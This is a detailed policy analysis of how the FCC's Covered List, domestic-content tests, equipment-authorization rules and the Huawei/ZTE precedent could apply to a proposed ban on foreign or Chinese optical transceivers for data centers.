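The domestic parts cost $290, or 58 percent of the total, so the module counts as foreign-produced. Chinese parts make up only 12 percent. The main problem is the Taiwanese chip, which counts as foreign even if an American company designed it. Replacing the Chinese parts with American ones at the same price would raise the domestic share to 70 percent, and the module would pass, but it would fail again in 2029.

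The wording of the cost test can change the result. The FCC's July proposal described the domestic percentage in one place as a share of the finished product's total cost and in another as a share of component costs. If the improved Texas module cost $800 to produce, including labor and testing, its domestic share would be only 44 percent of total cost. The FCC's August inverter definition clearly refers to component costs.

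The purchasing rules relax the content requirement for certain commercially available off-the-shelf goods, and Morrison Foerster treats such goods as a separate way to qualify as domestic. Transceivers are standard commercial products, so if that exception applied, a company might be able to assemble mostly Chinese parts in Texas and call the result domestic. The inverter definition requires 65 percent domestic content and does not mention the exception, so officials probably did not intend it to apply there. A transceiver definition should specify whether the exception applies.

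The role of design is also unresolved. Under the router finding, production covers "any major stage" of making a device, including design and development, so a module that an American factory builds to a foreign design could still be foreign-produced. In July the FCC tentatively chose the purchasing test, but it also asked whether foreign design work should count, and whether even one foreign-based employee on the design team would be enough. It invited comments on a stricter standard, under which all or virtually all of a product must be American, and on a looser one based on the rules of origin in trade law. The period for replies ended on September 21, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*.

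The FCC noticed a relevant inconsistency in the drone exemptions. If "foreign-produced" means "not a domestic end product", the Department of War did not need to exempt domestic end products in January. The exemption makes sense only if the department thought some domestic end products were foreign-produced.

A manufacturer's calculation under the 65 percent test would be hard to check. In an August 7 comment, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) pointed out that manufacturers do not have to disclose the origin or producer of every non-radio component. The FCC has proposed that applicants submit bills of materials, which list a product's hardware and software parts. Until it adopts such a requirement, the test depends heavily on what manufacturers tell the agency.

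### Conditional approval

A company whose product falls within a category can still ask for a conditional approval, a time-limited exemption from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security. For robots, only the Department of War can grant one. The reviewing department must find that the device does not pose the unacceptable risk that officials attributed to the category. The FCC then removes that model from the Covered List, and the company can apply for equipment authorization in the usual way.

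Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States* describes substantial disclosures that applicants must make about the company, its investors, its supply chain and its manufacturing, followed by further questions from officials. Applicants must also commit to a plan for moving production of the device to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. National Law Review described an "aggressive transition" to American manufacturing as an apparent prerequisite for router approvals. An approval lasts no more than 18 months, so a cloud company planning several years ahead would have to guess whether its supplier's exemption will be renewed.

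The approvals that the FCC cited in its July order went to these companies:

- **Drones and drone components:** SiFly Aviation, Mobilicom, ScoutDI and Verge Aero in March 2026, and sees.ai in April.
- **Routers:** Netgear and Adtran on April 14, and Amazon and its subsidiary eero on April 22.

None of them is Chinese. The Netgear and Adtran approvals came about three weeks after the router listing, and the March drone approvals came almost three months after the drone listing. The FCC gave these approvals as examples and keeps the full list on its website.

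Companies complain that they cannot tell what officials are looking for. In *FCC Expansion of Covered List to Include Foreign-Made Routers* (2026), eight trade groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and ITI, asked which security criteria matter besides place of manufacture, and what technical risk the FCC wanted to address. FDD, which supports tough restrictions, warned that Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the FCC apply different standards, which could slow the effort to secure supply chains.

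The trade groups' objection to the onshoring plan is reasonable. A company's promise to build a US factory is not evidence that the firmware in its current modules is safe. The promise does address dependence on foreign suppliers, so the requirement fits the government's argument about dependence much better than its argument about malware.

The ban's effect on transceivers depends largely on how officials grant exemptions to non-Chinese suppliers. If each supplier had to apply separately, with a factory plan, the ban could delay Japanese and American modules for months. But the Department of War can clear a whole class of products at once, as it did with toy drones and tax-credit inverters. If it exempted every supplier outside Chinese control on the day of the listing, the ban would apply only to Chinese-controlled suppliers, even if its text never mentioned China.

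### Three possible scopes and three difficult products

Officials could name particular Chinese companies, ban transceivers made in China, or ban all foreign-produced transceivers and then grant exemptions. The choice matters most when a transceiver's maker, factory and parts are from different countries.

| Product | Named Chinese companies | Made in China | All foreign-produced |
|---|---|---|---|
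| Chinese firm's module, assembled in Thailand | Banned | Probably allowed, unless design counts | Banned unless exempted |
| US firm's module, assembled in China | Allowed, unless a named company helped produce it | Banned | Banned unless exempted |
| US firm's module, assembled in the United States with Chinese parts | Allowed, unless a named company made its electronics | Probably allowed | Depends on the 65 percent test |

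A module that a Chinese manufacturer makes in Thailand is the most commercially important case, because Chinese manufacturers have plants in Southeast Asia. Listing the company would cover the module, because every such listing extends to subsidiaries and affiliates. The FCC also interprets "produced by" broadly, to mean having substantial responsibility for any major stage of making a device, including its design. A ban on products "made in China" might not cover the module. Guancha cautioned, however, that moving only the final assembly abroad may not be enough to avoid such a ban, because the FCC has not generally adopted the customs rule that assigns a product to the country of its last substantial transformation. The agency might also consider where engineers designed the module and who controls its firmware.

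A ban on Chinese-made products would cover an American company's transceiver module made in China, even if the company designed the hardware, wrote the firmware and owned the factory. A ban on products from listed companies would not cover the module unless a listed Chinese firm assembled it, in which case both companies could count as its producers. Under a ban on all foreign products, the American company would need an exemption, and the onshoring requirement would pressure it to move the work to the United States.

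License agreements complicate this further. The American module maker Eagle Electronics asked the FCC not to treat a device as foreign merely because its original design was. Its proposed exception would require an American company to control the design and firmware exclusively, block updates from anyone else, and provide an independent security evaluation. Another module maker, Telit Cinterion, wanted a wider definition covering any company that signs the firmware or controls its updates. Eagle's proposal would let an American factory build a secured version of a Chinese transceiver, which would reduce the security risk without giving up the Chinese technology. In July the FCC asked for comments on both proposals.

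An American module with Chinese parts may fall under a rule that took effect on October 13, 2026. The rule bars a device that contains a "logic-bearing" component from a company named on the Covered List, if the FCC would have refused the device had that company made all of it. Logic-bearing components process data digitally, so a signal-processing chip qualifies but a lens or a metal housing does not. Wiley reported that within about two weeks the FCC had used the rule against two products with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon.

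That rule applies only to companies named on the list. If officials named Innolight, an American company could no longer get approval for a new transceiver built around Innolight electronics. If they instead listed foreign-produced transceivers as a category, the rule would not apply, and only the share of domestic content would matter.

The wording of a company listing could also affect whole switches. TrendForce asked whether switches that contain Chinese optical parts would keep receiving FCC authorization. If the listing covered only "optical transceivers" produced by Innolight, switches containing them should still be authorized, because a switch is not a transceiver. If it covered all of Innolight's "telecommunications equipment", the phrase used for Huawei, the FCC could refuse to authorize an American switch with built-in Innolight optics.

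A ban on products made in China fits the government's stated fears worst of the three scopes. It would penalize an American company for its Chinese factory while leaving Innolight free to ship from Thailand. A company listing fits the malware concern best, since the danger comes from whoever controls the chips and firmware. The broadest scope would most help officials who want to move factories to the United States, but it requires exempting nearly every supplier they trust.

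### A ban limited to 3.2-terabit modules

In the autumn, officials were considering a ban on Chinese modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second. That threshold would make many of these problems less urgent, because the ban would affect almost nothing on sale today. Morgan Stanley expects volume production of 3.2-terabit modules in 2028 and wide deployment from 2029, according to a November report by the Chinese news site ifeng.

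Supply is the main argument for waiting, although the available figures measure different things. Counterpoint Research's two-thirds figure for Chinese companies is their share of units, while Fusion Worldwide reported that their share of revenue is about 60 percent. Those shares imply that the average Chinese module sells for roughly a quarter less than a competitor's. Counterpoint gives Innolight alone 27 percent of the data-center market, according to the Reuters story that Aaj TV reprinted. TrendForce estimates that Chinese companies will have 56 percent of the world's contract manufacturing capacity in 2026. Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, which export to North America, account for 46 percent of the world total.

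The 46 percent figure is probably the most relevant to American buyers, although those three companies also supply other countries. Li (2026) warned in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* that a ban could arrive before Western suppliers are ready to replace Chinese production. A 2028 start would give those suppliers about two years to expand.

Non-Chinese suppliers are also vulnerable to Chinese export restrictions, however. The lasers in transceivers depend on indium phosphide, a semiconductor material, and TrendForce warned that Beijing could respond to a ban by restricting exports of indium phosphide wafers. It could do that as soon as Washington published the ban, so the 3.2-terabit threshold would delay the direct loss of Chinese modules but not necessarily the retaliation.

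Nobody has yet convincingly estimated the cost of any version of the ban. CCIA (2026) estimated that the FCC's Covered List actions in 2026 could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency also adopts its proposed rules. CCIA represents technology companies that oppose the broad listings, and its figures cover measures already taken or proposed, not a transceiver ban. For its July order alone, the FCC estimated one-time costs below $300 million and yearly costs of at most $40 million. It thought the benefits could exceed $1 billion a year, but conceded they were difficult to quantify. A serious estimate for transceivers would have to include the cost of delayed data centers, which could easily exceed the price difference between modules.

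The threshold is harder to justify on security grounds. If a Chinese company's firmware is an unacceptable risk in a 3.2-terabit module, it is presumably a risk at 1.6 terabits too. Yet Chinese firms could keep introducing new 1.6-terabit models, and buyers could install two slower modules in place of one fast one. Officials would do better to argue from dependence, saying that existing data centers are already committed to Chinese suppliers and that the next generation is the last good chance to avoid repeating the mistake. A finding on that basis would at least explain why the ban starts at 3.2 terabits.

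Timing would also weaken such a ban. Wide deployment would begin in 2029, when the domestic-content threshold rises to 75 percent and a new president takes office. The next administration could reverse the finding before the ban had kept out many modules.

### Whether the Act allows a ban by place of production

The Secure Networks Act covers equipment "produced or provided by any entity" if the equipment that "such entity" produces poses an unacceptable risk. Opponents of category listings can argue that these words require officials to examine producers. A finding about all foreign routers does not identify an entity or assess its products. It treats factories in Taiwan and Shenzhen as the same risk, although different companies run them under different governments.

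Other parts of the record support this reading. The Act requires a "specific determination", a phrase that does not fit well with a finding about every router made outside one country. When Congress acted against dangerous equipment, it named companies: Huawei, ZTE and three others in section 889, and DJI and Autel in section 1709. For more than four years, the FCC's own list also named producers or providers. A challenger would also quote the August notice, in which the agency wrote that it had identified the inverters "by place of production, not by entity", although it meant only that certain rules for named companies did not apply.

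The eight trade groups argued more broadly in their May letter that Congress did not intend the Act to ban entire product categories "without a clear foreign adversary nexus", and that the router listing treated allies as potential adversaries. A ban confined to Chinese-made transceivers would largely answer that complaint. It would still face the objection based on the word "entity", because it would identify products by where they are made rather than by who makes them.

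The government can reply that "any entity" should be read literally, so a finding that all foreign routers are dangerous is a finding about the routers of each company that makes them. Federal law also generally allows a singular word in a statute to include the plural, so "such entity" can refer to many companies. On this view, the Act limits who may make a finding, but not how many producers one finding may cover. FCC staff have adopted that position in practice by accepting each category finding as a "specific determination".

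In its supporting submission to the FCC, FDD (2026) gave a reason to prefer this reading. It wrote that entire supply chains, from components to finished products, pose an unacceptable risk, and that the agency was right to widen its scrutiny to match. It also wrote that the agency's approach rests on statute and case law, but its statutory example, section 1709, is weak because that section concerned two named companies. Section 1709 shows that Congress wanted action on drones, but not that Congress approved of listing them by country.

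The government's reading of "any entity" is plausible, but it gives "such entity" very little effect. If the place of production is enough, Congress could have left the producer out of the sentence. The objection is therefore serious, and it is stronger for transceivers than for drones, because with drones officials can at least point to a law that named the leading manufacturer.

Officials could write one entry for a category of transceivers and another for named companies, so that the second could survive if a court struck down the first. The FCC wrote two such entries for drones in December 2025, when it listed all foreign-produced drones as a category and separately listed the equipment that section 1709 covers, which is the entry for DJI and Autel. Naming companies would also help because a manufacturer can leave a category based on foreign production by moving production to the United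 States, perhaps through a joint venture or a license to a domestic producer. Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* raised these possibilities for DJI and Autel. A transceiver finding that named Innolight and Eoptolink as well as the category would close that route, but officials would need to explain what makes each company's modules dangerous.

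## Turning a listing into an import ban

Adding transceivers to the Covered List would not by itself block imports, however officials word the entry. Congress created the list mainly to keep federal subsidies from paying for dangerous equipment. The import ban comes from equipment authorization, which the FCC created to stop electronic devices from interfering with radio signals. That system suits transceivers less well than phones and home routers, and an importer could argue that many transceivers don't need authorization.

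### Where the import ban comes from

Section 302 of the Communications Act, the FCC's founding law, lets the agency regulate the "interference potential" of devices that can emit radio-frequency energy. The section also makes it illegal to import, sell or ship a device that breaks those regulations. The authorization requirement comes from those regulations and covers both selling a device and importing it for sale.

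For decades the FCC looked only at whether a device met its technical standards. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 added a security condition by requiring the agency to finish a rule, already under way, against authorizing equipment on the Covered List. The FCC finished it in November 2022. The central provision, section 2.903 in the eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures* (2026), bars any equipment on the list from being authorized.

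The Act leaves a gap that matters for transceivers. The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes the Act as banning "reviewing or approving applications for covered equipment". But companies that sell data-center hardware mostly don't apply to the FCC, because they may declare their own products compliant. The FCC's rules extend the ban to these self-declared devices and even to exempt ones. A challenger could argue that this extension rests on section 302 alone, without an order from Congress. The FCC can answer that Congress is unlikely to have passed a ban that companies could avoid by declaring their own compliance.

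### Who checks, and when

Certification is the stricter form of authorization. The applicant sends test data to a Telecommunication Certification Body, a private certifier that the FCC recognizes. The applicant also signs a statement that section 2.903 does not bar the device, discloses whether it is on the Covered List, and names an agent in the United States who can accept legal papers. If the list changes before the certifier decides, the applicant has to sign again. A certified device carries an FCC ID that anyone can look up.

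Commercial digital equipment can use the lighter route, the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity. A responsible company in the United States, normally the importer for foreign goods, has the device tested and keeps the results. The FCC sees them only if it asks. The records include a signed certification that no entity identified on the Covered List produced the device.

That certification doesn't require importers to declare where a device was made. If officials listed foreign-produced transceivers as a category, an importer could truthfully sign the certification for a module that section 2.903 bars, although selling the module would still be illegal.

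The FCC does control who performs the tests. Since 2025 it has refused results from any laboratory owned or controlled by a "prohibited entity", a category that includes companies on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list. The Pentagon added Innolight to that list in June 2026. The one consequence under FCC rules is that Innolight's own laboratories can't do the testing behind a declaration, though the company can still pay an independent laboratory to do it.

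The importer or its customs broker first decides whether a shipment meets the FCC's import conditions. US Customs and Border Protection can then stop the goods. The FCC considered requiring companies to print the FCC ID on packaging, which would have helped officers spot unauthorized devices, but decided against it in July 2026. The requirement would not have helped officers check self-declared devices such as transceivers, which have no FCC ID.

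This process depends heavily on companies filing honest paperwork. In July 2026 the FCC ordered Odyssey Robot to explain why it should keep its authorizations, after it allegedly passed off foreign-made drones as American. The FCC admitted that its engineers had learned of the problem only because Odyssey named a US assembler, which no rule required it to do. The assembler said it had not built the devices.

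### Does a pluggable transceiver need its own authorization?

Part 15 of the FCC's rules covers "unintentional radiators", devices that emit radio energy as a by-product. A transceiver is one, because its circuits switch billions of times a second. The eCFR's *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* (2026) generally requires such devices to be authorized before they are marketed, with two exceptions that might apply to transceivers.

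Under one exception, a peripheral device or subassembly needs no authorization if its maker sells it "to an equipment manufacturer for further fabrication". That manufacturer must then get the finished product authorized before selling it. The exception plainly covers modules that a switch maker buys and builds into its switches.

The other concerns subassemblies of digital devices, which do not have to meet part 15's technical standards on their own, although a complete system that contains them must. Subassemblies include devices "enclosed solely within the enclosure housing the digital device", but exclude most peripherals.

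A supplier could reasonably argue that a pluggable module is a subassembly, because it slides into a port, takes its power from the switch and does nothing on its own. But its outer end sticks out of the case so that a technician can attach the fiber, which makes it hard to call the module "solely" enclosed. Part 15 also defines peripherals broadly, including input and output units and even a part inside a machine if it connects the machine to an external device by wire or cable. A transceiver fits that definition unless optical fiber doesn't count as cable, which seems unlikely.

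So the answer probably depends on who buys the module. A cloud company that orders loose modules is buying a peripheral, which needs at least a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity. A switch maker that builds the same module into its product can rely on the authorization for the switch. The difficult case is a cloud company that designs its own switches and calls itself an equipment manufacturer. But plugging a module into a finished port is hardly "fabrication", so the exception should not apply there.

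Supplier paperwork helps only a little. Companies keep their declarations in their own files, and the FCC has no public register of them. One public document, Quietek's undated *Statement of Conformity* from a test laboratory in Suzhou, covers six types of Innolight module in an older, slower format. It lists the modules as equipment in their own right and certifies them against European standards, including those for radio emissions and immunity to interference. Innolight evidently thought it worthwhile to test modules separately rather than leave all the testing to the switch makers. But the statement cites no FCC rule, so it is evidence of commercial practice in Europe and only weak evidence about American law.

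### What follows if transceivers are exempt

Equipment probably couldn't avoid the ban through an exemption. Section 2.903 expressly covers equipment "that would otherwise be exempt", and the FCC has maintained since 2022 that listed equipment can't use the exemptions. A named company faces a second barrier because everything it produces must go through certification, including products that would normally need no authorization.

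That second barrier applies only to companies on the list, so under a category listing the FCC would have to rely on section 2.903 alone. An importer could argue that section 2.903 only withholds authorization, which makes no difference to a product that never needed it. The FCC has the better argument, because the importer's reading would leave the reference to exempt equipment with no effect.

The larger problem is that a listing could also bar older models. The usual rule protects devices authorized before the listing, but exempt modules have no authorization. Under a strict reading, a listing would therefore bar every foreign-produced transceiver at once, including those that current construction depends on. Reuters's sources described a ban on new models only, so FCC staff would need to address this in the listing notice, perhaps with a waiver for models already on sale.

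Even if transceivers do need a declaration, the distinction between old and new models would be hard to enforce. The certification process produces a dated public grant. For a self-declared module, the main proof of age is a certification kept in the importer's own files, made as of the day the importer first imported or marketed the product. A dishonest importer would be tempted to backdate that document for a new model.

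### The July 2026 order on components

On July 22, 2026, all three FCC commissioners approved FCC 26-50, a combined order and proposal, according to an FCC news release (2026). The order banned "logic-bearing" components from listed companies, and the ban took effect in October.

The definition of a logic-bearing component is broad. It covers any part that uses digital techniques and generates timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second, and any part that uses radio-frequency energy to process data. A plain battery falls outside the definition, but a battery with a management system is probably covered. The definition also names modules and "sub-assemblies", so a supplier couldn't use the subassembly argument to escape the component ban.

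The FCC reasoned that a compromised chip can undermine the whole device, and that antivirus software and firewalls generally can't detect malicious circuits built into silicon. It quoted two Hudson Institute scholars, David Feith and Michael Sobolik, who had listed optical transceivers among the parts an adversary could exploit and called the risks "particularly pronounced with data centers".

This is the order behind Lee and Cheng's September headline about Chinese transceivers avoiding FCC curbs. The order does not exempt transceivers, though. Innolight's modules are unaffected only because the Covered List does not name the company. A new switch containing a Huawei transceiver could not get an authorization.

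The FCC did not ban software or firmware from listed companies. It also declined to adopt a proposal to ban components from every company under a foreign adversary's control, which would have covered Innolight without a listing. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) had objected in January that the proposal, which mentioned optical transceivers, went too far because no security body had made a finding about them. The FCC cited limited support in the record and left the question open.

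The association had less success on timing. It cited the Commerce Department's connected-car rule, which gave manufacturers until model year 2027 for software and 2030 for hardware. The FCC allowed 30 days after publication, saying a long transition would let companies "flood the market with potentially compromised devices". It exempted applications already filed, unless the applicant later changed a logic-bearing part. The FCC could set an equally short transition if it lists transceivers.

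### What the FCC proposed next

The second half of FCC 26-50 is a set of proposals, several of which would fix weaknesses that a transceiver ban would expose.

The most important proposal would require certification for every product in a listed sector, whoever makes it. The FCC proposed this for drones, drone components and routers, and asked whether to extend it to future sectors. For transceivers, it would largely settle the subassembly question, because even exempt products would need certification. Each model would have an FCC ID and a dated public grant. But American suppliers such as Coherent and Lumentum would also have to certify their modules, which are already in short supply. The FCC did not know how much work this would create, and asked whether the sectors it had in mind would account for closer to 10,000 or 100,000 products a year.

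Another proposal would require applicants to submit a bill of materials, a signed list of a device's hardware and software with the producer and place of production of each component and the share of component value from each country. They would have to report changes within 30 days. The FCC put the cost at up to $10,000 per device for hardware and under $5,000 per program for existing software, and guessed that about half of the equipment seeking authorization already meets the requirement. It also floated a narrower version limited to a few critical parts, including optical transceivers. These lists would make the domestic-content test much easier to check. But the proposal applies to companies seeking certification, so it would do little about transceivers if their suppliers could still declare their own compliance.

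The FCC also asked about putting time limits on authorizations. FDD supported a uniform expiry date, which would make the agency reconsider old approvals as new risks emerge. The Consumer Technology Association had already opposed the idea. With an expiry date, the transceiver ban would start with new models and then spread to every listed model as its authorization ran out, without any further decision.

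Finally, the FCC proposed to register self-declared devices and to tighten its import exceptions. A company may currently import up to 4,000 units of an unauthorized model for testing, whether or not the equipment is listed. The proposal would cut that limit to 40 for listed equipment. It would still allow imports for re-export or for the exclusive use of the US government, so a federal agency could import a module that a private cloud company could not. The FCC was still collecting replies on these proposals in September.

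### Whether a law about interference can do this work

INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members build networks and data centers, argued in September comments that the FCC is stretching section 302, which authorizes rules about interference (INCOMPAS, 2026). On that reading, the section could support a requirement that software keep a radio on its permitted frequencies, but it does not create a general power to regulate where every component comes from, because Chinese and American chips with the same emissions interfere with radio equally.

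The FCC mainly replies that section 302 requires its regulations to be "consistent with the public interest, convenience, and necessity", and that courts have accepted national security as part of the public interest, citing rulings involving Huawei and several Chinese phone companies. It also relies on other parts of the Communications Act, including a power to regulate apparatus with respect to its "external effects", and argues that "effective" use of the radio spectrum includes keeping dangerous devices off it. Finally, it points out that it regulates interference only at 9,000 cycles per second and above, so the component ban covers only parts that could cause interference.

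That last point doesn't fully answer the objection, because it shows that the FCC has authority over the device but not that this authority extends to the nationality of its chips. The court rulings are more useful, although the leading ones concerned subsidies and phone companies' permission to operate, not device approvals. The FCC itself seems somewhat unsure how far its authority extends. It limited the July ban to logic-bearing parts partly because that was "more consistent" with its legal authority, then asked the public whether it had the power to cover screws and nails.

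The objection is weaker against a listing than against the component ban. Once officials put transceivers on the Covered List, the FCC can cite the Secure Equipment Act, in which Congress itself made security a reason to refuse authorization. INCOMPAS accepts this, since it wants the FCC to implement the security bodies' findings and go no further. The objection would matter most for modules that involve no application for authorization, where the Act's wording gives the FCC less support.

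### Cutting off older models

A listing leaves authorized models on sale, and until late 2025 the FCC had no streamlined way to remove them. The Secure Equipment Act had barred it from using the 2022 rules to revoke earlier authorizations, but left it free to write separate rules on the subject. FCC chairman Brendan Carr (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, called the continued sale of old models a loophole, along with the use of listed companies' components. The FCC (2025) adopted a procedure for the first problem on October 28, 2025, and it took effect on December 26. It is now section 2.939(e), and it has four steps:

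1. Two FCC offices, one for engineering and one for public safety and homeland security, publish a notice identifying the devices by class, type or some other description.
2. In the notice, they assess the public interest, including the security risk and the effects on the economy and supply chains. They are to give particular weight to the original security finding.
3. The public has at least 30 days to comment.
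4. The offices decide whether to prohibit further importing and marketing, and give their reasons.

The authorization remains in place, so people who already own the equipment can keep using it. The FCC chose this form for its June 2026 action to avoid revoking authorizations, though FDD described the action as doing so.

The June action was the first use of the procedure, according to DroneXL (2026). Staff proposed it on March 27 and adopted it on June 26. They found that older models were still widely available and still dangerous (FCC, *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment*, 2026). For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, the prohibition covers only certain uses. Staff suspended it for one of these, the surveillance of critical infrastructure, until the FCC replaced the definition of critical infrastructure that the court had struck down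 in 2024. The new definition, in FCC 26-50, includes only systems "so vital" that losing them would be debilitating for the country.

Staff had an easy case in June. Nobody disputed the security concerns, and the opposition came largely from small dealers, such as one that held $28,000 of Hikvision inventory and earned all its revenue from the brand. Only a handful of companies made the equipment, buyers had alternatives, and the items listed in 2021 had received no new authorizations for more than three years.

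Transceivers would be a harder case, because alternatives are scarce and the buyers include some of the richest companies in the country. Staff would have to publish an assessment of how losing the transceivers would affect data center construction, which a listing does not require. If the agency targeted older modules, Microsoft and ITI would gain a formal way to make their supply argument at the FCC, though they might still lose because the security finding gets extra weight.

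The FCC might not wait years. *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026) proposed the same treatment for certain drones and drone components in July 2026, less than seven months after the FCC listed them. But a court could still strike down the procedure, because Hikvision is challenging the October 2025 rule.

### One module in four situations

Suppose that Innolight makes an 800-gigabit module in Thailand, and that an American importer tested it and signed a declaration in 2025. Officials then add transceivers to the Covered List without exempting Innolight. The table compares a category entry for foreign-produced transceivers with a company entry for all of Innolight's telecommunications equipment. It assumes that a module sold separately needs a declaration.

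| Situation | Category entry | Company entry |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 module, unchanged | Imports and sales continue | Imports and sales continue |
| The 2025 module with a new signal-processing chip | Banned | Banned |
| A new 1.6-terabit model | Banned | Banned |
| The new model inside a new American switch | Allowed if built in, unclear if plugged in | Switch refused authorization |

The importer can keep bringing in new units of the unchanged module until FCC staff use section 2.939(e) against it, because a declaration covers every later unit identical to the one the laboratory tested.

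A new chip ends that protection because the module is no longer identical and the importer can't make a new declaration. A firmware update that doesn't change the emissions might not need a new declaration, but the FCC was worried enough about leaving drones and routers with unpatched software that it waived its modification rules for them until 2029, issuing the router waiver on the day of the listing. Transceivers would need a similar waiver, or a ban meant to improve security could stop suppliers from fixing known flaws. A manufacturer can also lose its protection by replacing too many domestic parts. An American module that had passed the 65 percent test would then become foreign-produced, and the July order forbids changes that turn an authorized product into a listed one.

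The new model is the simplest case. Nobody can import it for sale without a conditional approval or a removal from the list.

The two entries differ most in how they treat switches. The component ban applies only under the company entry. Under the category entry, if the switch maker has permanently built in the optics, the FCC authorizes the switch as a whole and the foreign optics come in with it. If the module is plugged into a port, the result again depends on the subassembly question. The FCC could treat the module as a separate peripheral, which would make it a banned import. But if the module counts as part of the switch, a cloud company could order switches with every port filled and move the modules wherever it liked.

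That reading would also put American assembly at a disadvantage. A factory in Texas could not import the new Innolight modules to install in switches, but a factory in Mexico could install them and ship the finished switches to the United States. Officials could prevent both results by writing the entry to cover listed transceivers "whether imported separately or installed in other equipment".

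## Comparing the draft with the Huawei and ZTE restrictions

The FCC stopped authorizing new Huawei and ZTE equipment in November 2022, ten years after a congressional committee publicly warned American companies about both firms. In between, Congress, the Commerce Department and the FCC imposed other restrictions on the two companies, most of which still let private American buyers purchase their equipment. The transceiver draft would skip those steps and begin with the ban on new models. Officials who support it say they want to avoid another Huawei, but the draft differs from the Huawei precedent in several legally important ways.

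### A warning, two export controls and a purchasing ban

In October 2012, the House Intelligence Committee published a report on the security risks of Huawei and ZTE. Its investigators had interviewed officials at both companies' headquarters in February and April, according to the committee's *Chairman Rogers and Ranking Member Ruppersberger Warn American Companies*. Committee members met senior executives in Hong Kong in May, and both companies testified at an open hearing in September. The committee advised federal agencies to keep the companies' equipment out of sensitive systems and urged private companies to find other suppliers. The report had no legal force, but Huawei and ZTE had a chance to answer the allegations in public, which the makers of routers and drones did not get before the recent listings.

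The first binding measure arose from export violations. In 2017, ZTE admitted that it had illegally sent American technology to Iran. As part of the settlement, the Commerce Department imposed but suspended a seven-year denial order, which would cut ZTE off from goods and technology covered by US export rules. The department activated the order in April 2018 after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved. ZTE depended on American chips, and within weeks it announced that it had halted its main operations. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept a compliance team chosen by the department. The department lifted the order in July.

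Americans could legally buy ZTE phones throughout. The order stopped ZTE from getting the parts to make them.

Some senators thought the settlement was too lenient and tried to restore the penalties through that year's defense bill. The final law, which President Trump signed in August 2018, instead contained section 889, a set of limits on how the federal government spends money. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Corrigan, 2024) describes three of them. Federal agencies may not use covered equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua or Hytera, work with contractors that use it, or award grants or loans to buy it. The contractor rule has the widest effect because tens of thousands of companies do business with the government.

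Buyers with no federal contract or grant could still purchase equipment from the five companies. Corrigan cites a Georgetown University study that found at least 1,681 state and local government bodies bought equipment from these companies between 2015 and 2021. Nearly all of those purchases were legal.

Section 889 also exempts telecommunications equipment that cannot route or redirect user traffic or permit visibility into user data. A simple transceiver might qualify for that exception, even if Huawei made it. The Secure Networks Act has a similar capability requirement, but equipment can also meet it by allowing remote disruption of a network or posing another unacceptable risk, so the government has more ways to cover a transceiver under that law.

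In May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List, citing evidence that Huawei had evaded sanctions on Iran. American suppliers then needed a license to sell to Huawei, and the department's policy was normally to refuse one. Huawei lost access to Google's apps for its new phones, and later rules cut it off from many chips that foreign factories made with American technology. These measures did not prohibit a rural phone company from buying a Huawei base station, and the department issued a temporary license that let American companies help maintain existing Huawei networks.

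The Entity List and the denial order both restrict what a company can receive from the United States, but they don't restrict what Americans may buy from it. Either could still disrupt American buyers more than the draft would. If Innolight lost access to American signal-processing chips, it might be unable to build the older modules that the draft would leave on sale. An export control would therefore be a poor choice if officials want to protect data centers already under construction.

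### From subsidies to a ban on new models

The FCC's first step, in November 2019, was to bar carriers from using its Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service, to buy or maintain equipment from companies that threaten national security. Carriers could still buy Huawei equipment with their own money. The rule covered "any equipment or services produced or provided by" such a company, according to an FCC filing on omb.report, so nobody had to decide whether a particular device was essential to broadband.

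The FCC also made the threat findings itself, which it could not do when adding a company to the Covered List. It provisionally designated Huawei and ZTE as threats in 2019, took comments, and made the designations final in June 2020. The Huawei order fills nearly 30 pages of the agency's official record, judging by the page numbers cited in a later FCC notice.

By then Congress had passed the Secure Networks Act, which left judgments about risk to bodies other than the FCC. The first Covered List, in March 2021, named the same five companies as section 889. Listing had much less effect than it does today. Carriers could not spend certain FCC subsidies on listed equipment and had to report if they had obtained any, but the listing did not stop anyone from importing or selling it.

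The FCC spent the next 20 months turning the list into a market ban. It issued its proposal on June 17, 2021, took public comment, and voted 4–0 for the order in November 2022 (Wallsten 2026, *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better*). The order ended new authorizations for Huawei's and ZTE's telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, it prohibited only certain uses, but it froze their applications until they documented how they would prevent those uses.

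The order allowed companies to keep importing and selling models that the FCC had already authorized. In April 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) complained that this let dangerous equipment spread. FCC staff barred further imports of the older models in June (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*).

A transceiver ban could also take effect at once because of the 2022 order. In 2021, the FCC listed companies first and then asked the public what a listing should mean for imports. The order answered with a standing rule that any new entry blocks authorizations from the day it appears. The government could argue that the public has already had its chance to comment, but people who commented in 2021 were looking at a list of named companies, and few could have guessed that the rule would one day apply to every foreign-made drone or home router.

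### Paying carriers to remove old equipment

None of these measures removed the Huawei and ZTE equipment already in American networks. Most of it belonged to small rural carriers, which had bought it because it was cheap. The FCC ordered carriers that receive its subsidies to remove the equipment once Congress had provided money. The Secure Networks Act created a program, known in the industry as "rip and replace", to reimburse smaller companies for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment.

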